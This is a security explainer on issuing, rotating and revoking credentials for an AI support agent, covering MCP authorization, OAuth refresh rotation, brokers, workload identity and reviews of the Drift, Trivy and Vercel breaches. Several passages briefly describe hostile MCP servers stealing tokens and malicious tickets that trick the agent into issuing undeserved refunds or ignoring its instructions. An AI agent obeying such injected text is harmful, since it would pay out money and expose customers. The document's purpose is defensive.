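In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues therefore call fixed 90-day password resets a poor strategy and recommend random intervals. However, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) finds that periodic rotation is a best response in a related game, where the attacker notices when a key expires but the time until the next attack is random, with a fixed distribution. Random timing is most useful when the attacker can retake the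 key at once, and in that case the retailer also has to find out how the attacker keeps getting in.

Bowers and colleagues also calculate how often a company with 10,000 keys should rotate them. They assume that one attack costs $10,000 and captures every key, and that each key is worth $4 a year to the attacker, so the attack takes three months to pay for itself. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, even an attacker who can see the schedule has no reason to attack. At $1 per replacement, the company pays about $4 per key per year to avoid a loss of $200.

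The example depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If an automated attack cost $10, the attacker would recover that in about 2.2 hours. Replacing a key that often would take around 4,000 replacements a year, which would be worthwhile for the company only if each one cost less than five cents. Replacing keys by hand costs far more than that, so this strategy depends on issuing credentials automatically.

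#### Limits of the model

Real organisations rarely know an attacker's costs. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) calls it a fundamental limitation that the FlipIt game requires detailed knowledge of the attacker, and proposes learning a rotation schedule from whatever feedback the defender gets. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game but still assumes that a player controls either the whole resource or none of it, whereas a thief with a read-only help-desk key controls part of it.

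FlipIt also assumes that the value of control grows steadily with time, which isn't true for a thief who needs a key only once. The defender's move must also remove the attacker. For attacks on a whole organisation, van Dijk and colleagues define a move as a full clean-up, such as patching every machine, reinstalling important servers and changing passwords.

### Checking two published figures

GitGuardian correctly calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token makes the maximum exposure window 8,640 times shorter. It also says that this limits risk without removing it. The figure applies only to exposure time, and nobody measured the effect on losses.

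| Measure | 90-day key | 15-minute token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum exposure | 90 days | 15 minutes | 8,640-fold |
| Mean exposure, with revocation after 10 days | 9.4 days | 7.5 minutes | About 1,800-fold |
| Mean exposure, with revocation after 1 hour | 60 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8-fold |
| Chance of harm, with a five-minute average wait and no revocation | Almost 100% | 68% | About a third |

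The other figure comes from *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), which describes 100 agents working at the same time on two-minute tasks, with tokens that last 15 minutes. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends. Artis multiplies this by 100 agents and 1,000 daily cycles to get 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would still work.

That total requires 100,000 tasks a day. An agent working without a break can finish 720 two-minute tasks in 24 hours, so 100 agents can finish at most 72,000. At 72,000 tasks, the leftover token time would be 15,600 hours.

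The earlier *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* gives roughly the same total, about 21,000 agent-hours, for "1,000 invocations per day and 100 concurrent agents". If that means 1,000 tasks altogether, the correct figure is about 217 hours, a hundredth of the published one.

Even the corrected totals add up the lifetimes of many tokens that are valid at the same time. They are a reasonable way to compare two designs for the same system, but they don't show how long a thief could use any one stolen token. A thief who steals one of these tokens just as its task ends has 13 minutes to use it, whether the system runs 1,000 tasks a day or 72,000.

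### Why NIST treats passwords and keys differently

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives different advice on replacing passwords and cryptographic keys. Its *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which covers people signing in to government systems, prohibits those systems from requiring periodic password changes. But NIST's guidance on cryptographic keys sets cryptoperiods, or limits on how long a key should remain in use.

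In 2017, NIST reversed its advice to change passwords regularly. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) quotes the reason. People choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and they often make the new password by slightly altering the old one, such as by increasing a number at the end. A thief who knows the old password can try the same alterations, so changing it may not end the exposure.

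A computer that replaces an API key doesn't have this problem, because it can generate a new random string that is unrelated to the old one and that nobody has to remember. In this respect, the retailer's help-desk key is more like a cryptographic key than a password, although NIST's key guidance doesn't necessarily cover every API key or bearer token.

Barker and Barker (2025) published a draft of the sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* on 5 December 2025. Encryption Consulting, which sells key-management services, advises organisations to follow the fifth revision, from 2020, until the sixth is final.

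NIST still requires a password change when there is evidence of a compromise, even if an organization has dropped scheduled changes. If the retailer finds a hostile component on an employee's machine, it should replace the employee's password along with the agent's keys.

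## Issuing and rotating credentials

A hostile ticket server can copy only the credentials it can reach, so how the retailer issues credentials determines what an attacker can steal. Organisations commonly use six designs for issuing them. The retailer can combine these designs because its help-desk and payment access come from different companies.

| Design | What the agent holds | What a thief gains from one copy |
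|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement of a static key | The key | Access until the retailer cancels that key |
| Secret created on demand by a vault | A temporary secret and a way to log in to the vault | Access until the secret expires |
| OAuth with rotating refresh tokens | An access token and a refresh token | Access until the access token expires, or longer with the refresh token |
| Workload identity | A short-lived token | Access until the token expires |
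| Token bound to a private key | A token and the use of a key | Nothing without the key |
| Broker that makes the call | The name of a connection | Nothing that works from another machine |

An attacker with a foothold gains more than the last column shows, because every design lets the agent keep working and the attacker can act through it. The designs differ most in what the attacker keeps after losing the foothold.

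### Replacing a static key without an outage

Suppose the help-desk company offers only static keys. If the retailer cancelled the old key before the ticket server had loaded the new one, the support agent would stop in between. The help desk therefore has to accept two keys for a short time. An automated job can then make the change in five steps:

1. It asks the help desk for a second key with the same read-only permission.
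2. It puts the new key in the ticket server's settings and restarts the server.
3. It reads a test ticket with the new key.
4. It watches the help desk's usage log until an hour has passed without any use of the old key.
5. It cancels the old key.

The overlap gives a thief slightly longer access. With weekly replacement and a one-hour overlap, a key stolen on its first day works for up to seven days and one hour. Failing to revoke the old key is much worse, because the retailer then has two working keys and may have forgotten one of them.

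The fourth step can also reveal a theft. If something is still using the old key after the ticket server has switched, either an employee has forgotten about a script that uses it or somebody else has a copy. The job should alert a person instead of just waiting.

The rotation job needs permission to create and cancel keys, which makes its own credential more valuable than the ones it manages. The job should run on a separate machine from the agent.

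### Secrets created on demand

A vault is a program that stores secrets and gives them to authorised users and software. Moving the retailer's static key into a vault removes it from the configuration file, but the ticket server still receives the same long-lived key every time it starts. A vault helps more when it creates a new secret for each request.

For example, the support agent might need to look up delivery dates in the retailer's own order database. The agent logs in to the vault and requests access. The vault, which has administrator rights on the database, creates a new database user with a random password and permission to read only the delivery table. The vault deletes that user after 15 minutes, so a stolen password works for at most that long. Each task also gets its own user name, so the database's log shows which task leaked the password.

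This works only if the vault can create and delete accounts in the other system. Most databases allow that, but a help-desk service may not. The agent also needs a way to log in to the vault. If it uses a static password stored in a file, a thief can copy it and request new secrets indefinitely. Workload identity, described below, removes the need for such a password.

### OAuth tokens and refresh-token rotation

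The payment server uses OAuth. With refresh-token rotation, its authorization server replaces the access token and the refresh token at every renewal and stops accepting the old refresh token.

Suppose a thief copies refresh token R1 and uses it before the agent does. The thief receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. When the agent later presents R1, the authorization server detects that it has already been used and can cancel every token that came from the original sign-in. The server can do the same if the agent uses R1 first and the thief tries it later. The server can't distinguish the agent from the thief, so an employee has to sign in again.

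The alarm goes off only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. With 15-minute access tokens, a working agent renews several times an hour and would soon trigger it. With eight-hour tokens, that could take most of a working day. If the employee has stopped using the agent, the thief can keep renewing without triggering the alarm. The authorization server should therefore also limit how long renewals can continue, for example by requiring a new sign-in every day.

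For apps that act on behalf of users, GitHub (2020) introduced access tokens that expire after eight hours and refresh tokens that are valid for six months. Each renewal also returns a new refresh token. Expiry is still optional for app developers, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*.

### The MCP rules on audience and lifetime

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has stricter rules for a token's intended recipient than for its lifetime. The table combines MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) with its main *Authorization* (2026) rules.

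| Subject | Rule for systems that use MCP authorization | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | Required |
| Passing tokens on | A server may not forward the client's token to another service | Required |
| Storage | Clients and servers store tokens securely | Required |
| Access-token lifetime | Authorization servers issue short-lived tokens | Recommended, with no figure |
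| Refresh tokens | Authorization servers rotate them for public clients | Required |
| Scope | Clients request only the permissions they need | Recommended |

A token's audience is the service it is for. Suppose the retailer also connects a remote weather server that turns out to be hostile. The weather server receives a token from the agent and tries it at the payment server, which refuses it because the token names a different audience. If the payment server needs data from a bank, it has to get a separate token from the bank. These rules don't help if a thief steals the payment token, because the payment server is supposed to accept that token.

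Clients must name the intended server even when the authorization server doesn't support this feature. Without that support, the payment server needs another way to verify that a token is meant for it.

MCP requires token rotation only for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app installed on employees' laptops. In May 2026, before the current version came out, the NSA criticised MCP for recommending expiry and rotation without mandating any management of token lifetimes. The rotation requirement makes that criticism too strong for the current rules. But authorization as a whole remains optional, and a token that lasts a week could still conform because the rules don't define "short-lived".

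None of this applies to the retailer's ticket server, because local servers take their credentials from the environment. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's authorization group lists credentials for local servers as a topic for discussion, so the protocol has no settled pattern for them yet. The retailer has to decide for itself how long its help-desk key lasts.

Companies can also manage access to remote servers centrally. The Model Context Protocol has a stable extension that lets an organisation's identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins, connect people to approved servers when they first sign in. This should also give the retailer one place to end an employee's access.

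### Workload identity

A program in a cloud data centre doesn't need a stored key, because the platform that started it already knows what it is. With workload identity, the platform vouches for the running program:

1. The platform starts the agent and records its identity.
2. The agent asks the platform for a signed statement of that identity.
3. The agent presents the statement to the service that issues credentials.
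4. The issuer checks the platform's signature and returns a short-lived token with the permissions assigned to that agent.
5. The agent repeats the exchange before the token expires.

An attacker who searches the agent's files won't find a long-lived key, but any program that can send requests as the agent may also be able to get a token from the platform. The retailer should run its ticket server in a separate container with its own identity, so that the server can't obtain the agent's other permissions.

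In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (March 2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues proposed using workload identity and OAuth for agents instead of inventing a new protocol. The approach works best for agents in the cloud. Ganesan objects that workload identity works poorly on developers' laptops and has no role for a human approver.

### Lifetimes in current documentation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials to software that takes on a role, a named set of permissions. AWS's *maxSessionDuration* gives the default lifetime of these credentials, and its *Methods to assume a role* gives the minimum and the limit for software that uses one role to take on another. AWS's *durationSeconds* gives the different limits for individual users' session credentials. A GitHub App can act for an organisation instead of a person by using an installation token. Microsoft's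 *Identify supported Access Tokens* gives the lifetime of this token.

| Credential | Default or fixed lifetime | Available range |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours |
| AWS role credentials obtained through another role | Varies | At most 1 hour |
| AWS session credentials for a user | 12 hours | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
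| GitHub App user token, with expiry turned on | 8 hours | Fixed |
| GitHub refresh token | 6 months | Fixed |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | Fixed |

GitGuardian suggests that credentials for agents working directly with users last at most 15 minutes, which is the minimum AWS allows. Every default or fixed lifetime in the table is at least an hour. Microsoft calls installation tokens secure partly because they expire in an hour, but thieves using automated tools often need only minutes.

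### Tokens bound to a private key

Unlike a bearer token, a key-bound token works only if the sender proves it holds a particular private key. In OAuth, the usual method is DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession".

The client generates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests an access token, it signs the request with the private key, and the authorization server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every later call, the client signs a short statement of the request's web address, type and time. The payment server checks that the signature matches the fingerprint and that the statement describes the request it has just received.

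If a token is bound to a signing key, a thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the new signature needed to use it. Binding would also weaken an attack like Forever Security's redirection of Claude Code. The attacker's server would receive a token and a signed statement, but the statement would be for the wrong address, so the real service would reject both.

The protection depends on where the private key is stored. If it is in an ordinary file beside the token, a malicious component can copy both. Secure hardware, such as a dedicated chip in a laptop, can use a key without letting software read it. Malware on the laptop may still request signatures while it is running, but it can't copy the key. The payment company also has to support key-bound tokens, because MCP's basic rules use bearer tokens.

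### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, would combine key-bound tokens with human approval. It borrows from passkeys, the key pairs that people use instead of passwords. A browser lets people use a passkey only on the site it belongs to, so a fake site can't capture a usable login. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because each use needs a human gesture.

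The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps a different private key in secure hardware for each service. For the retailer, it would work as follows:

1. An employee reads a description of what the agent may do, called a mandate, and signs it with a passkey. The mandate could permit refunds at the payment company until Friday and require fresh approval for large ones.
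2. The agent requests a refund. The program that runs the agent, and not the model, supplies the address from the live connection.
3. The authenticator checks the address and the action against the mandate.
4. If the refund needs approval, the employee sees its details on a phone and approves that one action.
5. The authenticator signs the request. The payment company checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived, key-bound access token.

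The payment company would also learn which of four levels of protection the agent's key has. At the lowest level, the key is stored in software, and at the highest, hardware isolates both the key and the agent's code. A package registry could require the second-highest level and a person's approval before an agent publishes anything.

Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements. Instead, Ganesan compares the design on paper with five incidents from 2025 and 2026, and judges that it would have blocked three of them and contained the other two, meaning those attacks would have started but done less damage.

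Some of these judgements assume changes beyond giving agents hardware keys. One of the three "blocked" incidents is the Nx "s1ngularity" attack, in which malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan counts it as blocked because the machines would have had no credentials on disk. But giving agents hardware keys doesn't delete the developers' own tokens, so the attack would fail completely only if developers gave up their stored credentials too. Blocking the Shai-Hulud worm would also require package registries to demand human approval for each release.

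Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. Employees who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. For services that don't adopt the design, the authenticator would fall back on ordinary tokens obtained through a broker.

### A broker that makes the call

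With a broker, the agent never holds a credential. The agent sends a request that names a connection, such as "help desk". The broker checks whether the agent may use that connection, adds the stored key, forwards the request and returns the answer. A hostile component that searches the agent's files and environment won't find a key, but it may be able to send its own requests through the broker.

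#### The vault-boundary experiment

On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested whether Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker, keeps credentials away from an agent's code (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). They all work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account.

The team did two experiments from inside the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code. The first had access to one connection, to FRED, an economic data service, and the second had access to one connection, to GitHub. The team wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

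| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask GitHub for the account's identity without supplying a credential | Succeeded, so the broker had added one |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files | No credential found |
| Send requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Ask OpenAI's service for a list of models | Refused in both experiments for lack of a credential |
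| Ask two cloud platforms' identity services for credentials | No answer within six seconds |
| Ask FRED for data | Failed, because the broker was set to put the key in the wrong part of the request |

All 16 scored probes met their security expectations. The GitHub request is especially important because, without it, the clean results could have come from a system that never attached credentials to anything. The FRED experiment's clean results are weaker evidence because its connection never authenticated, so there may have been no key to leak.

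The FRED failure also shows that a broker can store a key safely and still be useless until someone configures it correctly. The retailer should make a test call through each connection before relying on it.

Sixteen probes of one product can't show how often brokers fail. Kenney and colleagues searched for known credential formats, so they could have missed a credential in an unusual format. They did not test redirects to other addresses or a hostile service at the permitted address, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys or whether it rotates them on time. The results are good evidence that the GitHub credential stayed out of the places the team checked. An independent test with active attackers would reveal much more about the product.

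### When a renewal fails

Short-lived credentials must be renewed many times a day. An agent running around the clock needs at least 24 tokens a day if each lasts an hour, and at least 96 if each lasts 15 minutes. If the renewal service fails, agents stop working once their current tokens expire.

Agents are less likely to lose access during an authorization server outage if they renew their tokens early and keep retrying. Suppose agents renew one-hour tokens after 40 minutes. When an outage begins, their tokens have between 20 and 60 minutes left. If renewals are spread evenly and the outage lasts 30 minutes, a quarter of the agents lose access before the server recovers. With 15-minute tokens renewed after ten minutes, all the agents lose access, because no token has more than 15 minutes left when the outage begins.

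The retailer can run a standby authorization server, alert someone at the first failed renewal and spread out renewals so they don't all arrive at once. It could also use 15-minute tokens for refunds and longer ones for low-risk work that must continue during an outage. For static keys, the equivalent precaution is to keep the old key working until the new one passes its test.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

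A one-hour token will expire before an agent finishes a three-hour task. In *Add auto-refreshing of App installation access tokens*, a developer discussion, one participant showed the same GitHub request working after five minutes and failing an hour later with the error "401 - Bad credentials".

The client should get a new token shortly before the old one expires, and renew and retry if a request fails because the token has expired. For OAuth services, this requires a refresh token. The Model Context Protocol project found that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't explicitly requesting refresh tokens because they didn't know whether the authorization server supported or expected this. The July 2026 rules describe how a client can find out and request one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that business software has handled long background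 jobs this way for years, but that agents may make such jobs more common.

A 401 error means that the payment server rejected the refund request, so repeating it is safe. If the connection drops instead, the refund may already have gone through, and a retry could pay the customer twice. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't itself prevent a repeated request from taking effect again. The retailer should attach a unique reference to every refund and use a payment service that ignores duplicates.

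When one role is used to assume another, AWS limits the resulting credentials to one hour, even if the second role's maximum is 12 hours. A longer task has to assume the role again each hour.

### Services that offer only static keys

Many services still offer only static keys. The retailer can limit the damage by requesting the narrowest key available, keeping it in a broker, and replacing it on a schedule, with a period when both the old and new keys work. If the service can restrict a key to certain network addresses, a stolen copy won't work from the thief's own computer.

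A broker reduces the number of places from which someone can steal the key, but it doesn't shorten the key's life, so the retailer still has to replace it. The retailer can also require short-lived tokens when it next renews the help-desk contract.

### The vault or broker as a target

A broker that holds every agent's credentials is a more valuable target than any one agent. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them. The Smithery flaw showed the same danger in a service for MCP servers.

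The retailer can limit what an attacker could steal from a broker by storing as few permanent secrets as possible. A broker that gets a 15-minute token for each task exposes less if compromised than one that stores many static keys, although the retailer must still protect whatever authority the broker uses to get those tokens. Payment credentials can go in a separate broker from ticket credentials, on a machine that runs no third-party components. Each agent should be able to request by name only the connections it needs.

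The retailer also needs to be able to replace every credential in the broker quickly, and it should practise doing so. A list of the credentials, with the owner and replacement steps for each, makes this possible even when the broker is offline.

### Short lifetimes and narrow permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete and cover only the resources and operations the job needs. The retailer needs both limits, as a simple calculation shows.

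A limit on how much a credential can spend can reduce losses from theft more than a short lifetime does. Suppose a thief steals a 15-minute token that can issue unlimited refunds of £50 each. On average, the token has 7.5 minutes left, so at one refund a second the thief can issue 450 refunds worth £22,500. If the thief instead steals a static key that works for ten days, but the payment company limits it to £500 of refunds a day, the loss is about £5,000.

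The payment company has to enforce the limit. An instruction in the refund skill won't stop a thief, who has no reason to use the skill, and a malicious ticket may cause the agent to ignore the instruction.

Some systems can narrow a credential's permissions when they issue it. In AWS, a temporary credential issued with a session policy has only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. If a role can read and delete files but the session policy permits only reading, the agent can't delete anything during that session.

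MCP lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses an action, a process called step-up authorization. This is better than requesting every permission at sign-in. However, the client normally asks for a new token that includes both its earlier permissions and the new ones, so a long-running agent can gradually collect broad access. The retailer should return to a narrow token once the agent no longer needs the extra permission.

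Like a short lifetime, a broker does little to limit the harm from a powerful key, because the agent can still ask the broker to use it. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgement, before and after adding their vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

### The support agent's tickets and refunds

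The retailer's two credentials need different designs because the help desk in this example offers only static keys, while the payment company supports OAuth.

| | Reading tickets | Issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Static, read-only key | Access token and rotating refresh token |
| Holder | Broker on a separate machine | The agent's client, under a user account that the ticket server can't read |
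| Lifetime | Replaced weekly, with a one-hour overlap | 15 minutes for the access token, with a new sign-in every day |
| Permission | Read tickets, at the help desk's address only | Refund up to £50 per order and £500 a day, to the original card |
| Gain for a thief with one copy | No key to copy from the agent's machine | Small refunds until expiry, or until the refresh-token alarm |

When the customer with the broken kettle writes in, the ticket server sends its request to the broker. The broker checks that the request only reads a ticket, adds the help-desk key and forwards the request. Some servers won't start without a key in their environment, so the retailer may have to supply a dummy value.

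The agent then requests a £40 refund. The client attaches a token whose audience is the payment server, and the payment company checks the amount against both limits. If the payment company supports key-bound tokens, the retailer should keep the private key in the machine's secure hardware, which would make a copied token useless on any other machine.

The payment company should ask an employee to approve each refund above £50 individually. A broader token obtained through step-up authorization would be less safe, because the agent could use it for other large refunds until it expired. The daily limit also caps the losses from attackers who write tickets that trick the agent into issuing small undeserved refunds.

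## Revoking and replacing credentials after a compromise

Suppose the retailer learns that the ticket server it updated eight days ago contains code that steals credentials. Suppose it also skipped the precautions above, so the server runs under the agent's user account and can open every file the agent can. Deleting the server stops it from stealing more, but the thief may already have working copies of the retailer's keys.

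### The order of work

The retailer's response has seven steps:

1. Disconnect the agent's machine from the network, and stop all other agents from loading the ticket server.
2. Copy the machine's memory, disk and logs before anyone cleans it.
3. List every credential that the ticket server could have reached.
4. Revoke those credentials from a different machine, including login sessions and refresh tokens.
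5. Erase the infected machine and rebuild it from trusted sources.
6. Issue new credentials from a clean machine and load them onto the rebuilt one.
7. Search the logs of every connected service for use of the old credentials, starting from the day of the bad update.

Several people can work on the first four steps at once. Disconnecting the machine does not stop a thief from using a copied payment token elsewhere, so responders should cancel that token without waiting for the disk copy to finish. The most urgent credentials are those that can create more access or harm other people, such as administrator logins and the tokens developers use to publish packages.

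Changing a password or key may leave existing sessions open. A session is a saved login, and at many services it continues until someone ends it separately. The retailer also has to revoke stolen refresh tokens separately and look for anything the thief created with the stolen credentials, such as a new user on the payment account.

The overlap between old and new keys in a scheduled rotation would give a thief more time to use the old key, so the retailer should revoke that key first, even though the support agent will stop working for a while.

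#### What to put on the list

The retailer can seldom prove which files a thief copied, because many machines keep no record of programs reading files. It should therefore base the list on what the server's user account could open:

| Credential | How the ticket server could reach it | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk key | In its own environment | Cancels the key |
| Payment access and refresh tokens | In a file under the same user account | Revokes both, along with the sign-in that produced them |
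| Key for the model provider | In the host's environment | Cancels the key |
| An employee's browser logins | In the browser's stored data | Ends all sessions and changes the passwords |
| Passwords that customers put in tickets | In the text of the tickets | Warns the customers, who have to change them |

If a retailer replaces only its help-desk key because its logs show someone misusing that key, a thief who also stole the payment token could use it a month later.

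#### Why new keys have to wait for a clean machine

If an employee creates a new payment key on the infected machine, the malware can copy that one too. The retailer may then believe it has dealt with the theft and stop investigating while the thief still has access to the machine.

Uninstalling the component may not remove the malware. In March 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that this version installed a second program on developers' computers, which ran in the background and repeatedly checked for more code to download. It also explains how to find and delete that program. Rebuilding the machine is safer because it also removes anything nobody has found. The retailer must reinstall the approved version of its ticket server, 2.1, when it rebuilds, rather than restore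 a backup that contains the bad update.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a website chatbot from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers. Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for these connections, as SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains, so an attacker who broke into Salesloft's cloud systems could also reach its customers' Salesforce data.

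The timeline below combines Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* with an account by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker enters Salesloft's GitHub account, downloads code and adds a guest user |
| Date not published | The attacker takes customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's AWS environment |
| 8–18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
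| 12 August | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects the problem and revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Salesloft revoked the tokens on the day it reported the problem, 12 days after the thefts from Salesforce began and two days after they ended. Revoking the tokens faster would have made little difference without faster detection.

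Salesloft initially said that the incident did not affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Google's security researchers confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*).

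Salesloft could cancel all the OAuth tokens at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke each key at the service that issued it, because Salesloft could not cancel those keys itself.

The stolen data contained more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cloudflare searched its own stolen support cases, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign of misuse. It notified affected customers on 2 September, ten days after learning of the breach.

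#### What shorter lifetimes would have changed

The attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases about four and a half days after first logging in to its Salesforce account. A one-hour access token copied once would have expired by then. Cloudflare has since started replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. If it had already been doing so, and each rotation was equally likely to happen at any time in the week, the chance of a rotation during that gap would have been about 65% (4.54/7).

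Both calculations assume that the attacker couldn't get the replacement token. But Salesloft would have stored each new token in the cloud environment where the attacker found the first one, and a stolen refresh token could also have renewed the access. The copying took just over three minutes, so even a 15-minute token would have been enough for an attacker who had already studied the account.

Restricting the tokens to the network addresses Drift used could have helped more. Clari/Salesloft published those addresses and told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have refused the attacker's connections.

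### Trivy, February and March 2026

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many companies run it in their automated build systems, which also hold credentials for publishing packages and managing cloud accounts. An attacker broke into the project twice within a month.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The attacker exploits a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and steals a privileged token |
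| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces credentials |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attacker starts replacing Trivy's releases with versions that steal credentials |
| 19 March, 20:38 | The team identifies the attack and begins removing the malicious versions |
| 20 March, 05:40 | The last of these versions becomes unavailable |
| 22 March, 15:43 | The attacker publishes two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a store for packaged software |
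| 23 March, 01:40 | Those versions become unavailable |

Aqua Security attributes the second intrusion to incomplete rotation after the first, saying the March replacement was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with working credentials. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), is more cautious. It says the team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, so the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during the few days the rotation took.

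Replacing stolen keys one at a time can leave a thief with access. Suppose a build system has two keys, A and B, and a thief has both. On Monday, the team replaces A and stores the new key in the build system. The thief uses B, which still works, to open the build system and copy the new A. On Wednesday, the team replaces B, but the thief still has a working copy of the new A. Revoking both old keys before issuing either new one would have prevented this.

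It is still unclear which credential let the attacker back in. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an outside analysis, first reported that the team had never replaced the access token of its automated account, aqua-bot. Proulx later corrected this, because scheduled jobs that used the token had failed and then recovered in a way that pointed to a replacement around 28 February. He also found that the team had never replaced a key it had used to sign packages since 2019. There is good evidence that the first rotation failed to shut the attacker out, but it doesn't show whether the team missed a credential or the attacker stole a new one.

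The attacker also interfered with the response. According to Proulx, aqua-bot deleted the public discussion where users had been coordinating after the February theft. When a new discussion opened, 47 accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds. A response team should therefore talk somewhere the attacker can't access with the stolen credentials.

The Trivy team eventually reset every credential. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk apologised on the project's behalf for failing to protect its releases and for not responding well enough.

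#### What shorter lifetimes would have changed

About 20 days passed between the first theft and the malicious releases of 19 March. A one-day token stolen in February would have expired well before then, but the attacker could still have had access if they had used it to get another credential or had kept a foothold. Aqua Security says it is moving away from long-lived tokens.

Short-lived credentials would also have helped Trivy's users. The malicious code ran inside their builds and collected whatever credentials were there, including short-lived ones that were still valid. BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) makes this point but argues that the short validity still limits the damage significantly. A static cloud key, by contrast, would have worked until the company heard about the attack and replaced it.

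Short credential lifetimes would not have kept the malicious releases away from users. Pinning Trivy's main build action (a packaged step for automated builds) to a commit hash protected most users who did it, because the attacker had moved 76 of the action's 77 version tags but could not change what a commit hash refers to. Builds that pinned a version from before 9 April 2025 could still receive malicious code, because those versions loaded a second Trivy action without pinning it.

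### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, traces its breach to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used (Vercel, 2026). Context.ai said the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions (quoted in Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so Context.ai could easily have been missing from its list of suppliers.

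| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About February | Malware infects Context.ai, according to the security company Trend Micro |
| March | Context.ai finds an intruder in its AWS environment and closes the environment |
| Date not published | The attacker takes over the employee's Google account, enters Vercel's systems and reads customers' stored settings |
| 19 April | Vercel publishes the origin of the attack, and Context.ai says an intruder probably took OAuth tokens in March |
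| 22 April | Vercel reports a small number of additional compromised accounts |
| 16 October | Vercel closes the incident |

Vercel's bulletin doesn't give dates for the theft or its detection, so the exposure window is unknown.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the company hired a forensic firm in March and informed one affected customer it had identified. Only in April did it learn that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. Closing the AWS environment removed the intruder from Context.ai's computers, but Google still accepted the stolen tokens. If Context.ai had revoked every token stored in that environment in March, the attacker could not have used one against Vercel afterwards, though the attacker may already have done so by then.

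Applications often keep their keys in environment variables. The attacker read Vercel customers' variables that weren't marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later. Vercel tells customers to replace exposed keys before deleting a project or closing an account. Deleting a project doesn't cancel a database password stored in it, and the customer may lose the easiest record of which passwords to change.

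#### What shorter lifetimes would have changed

A stolen one-hour OAuth token would have stopped working in March unless the attacker also had a refresh token. Context.ai didn't specify in its statement which kind of token the attacker took.

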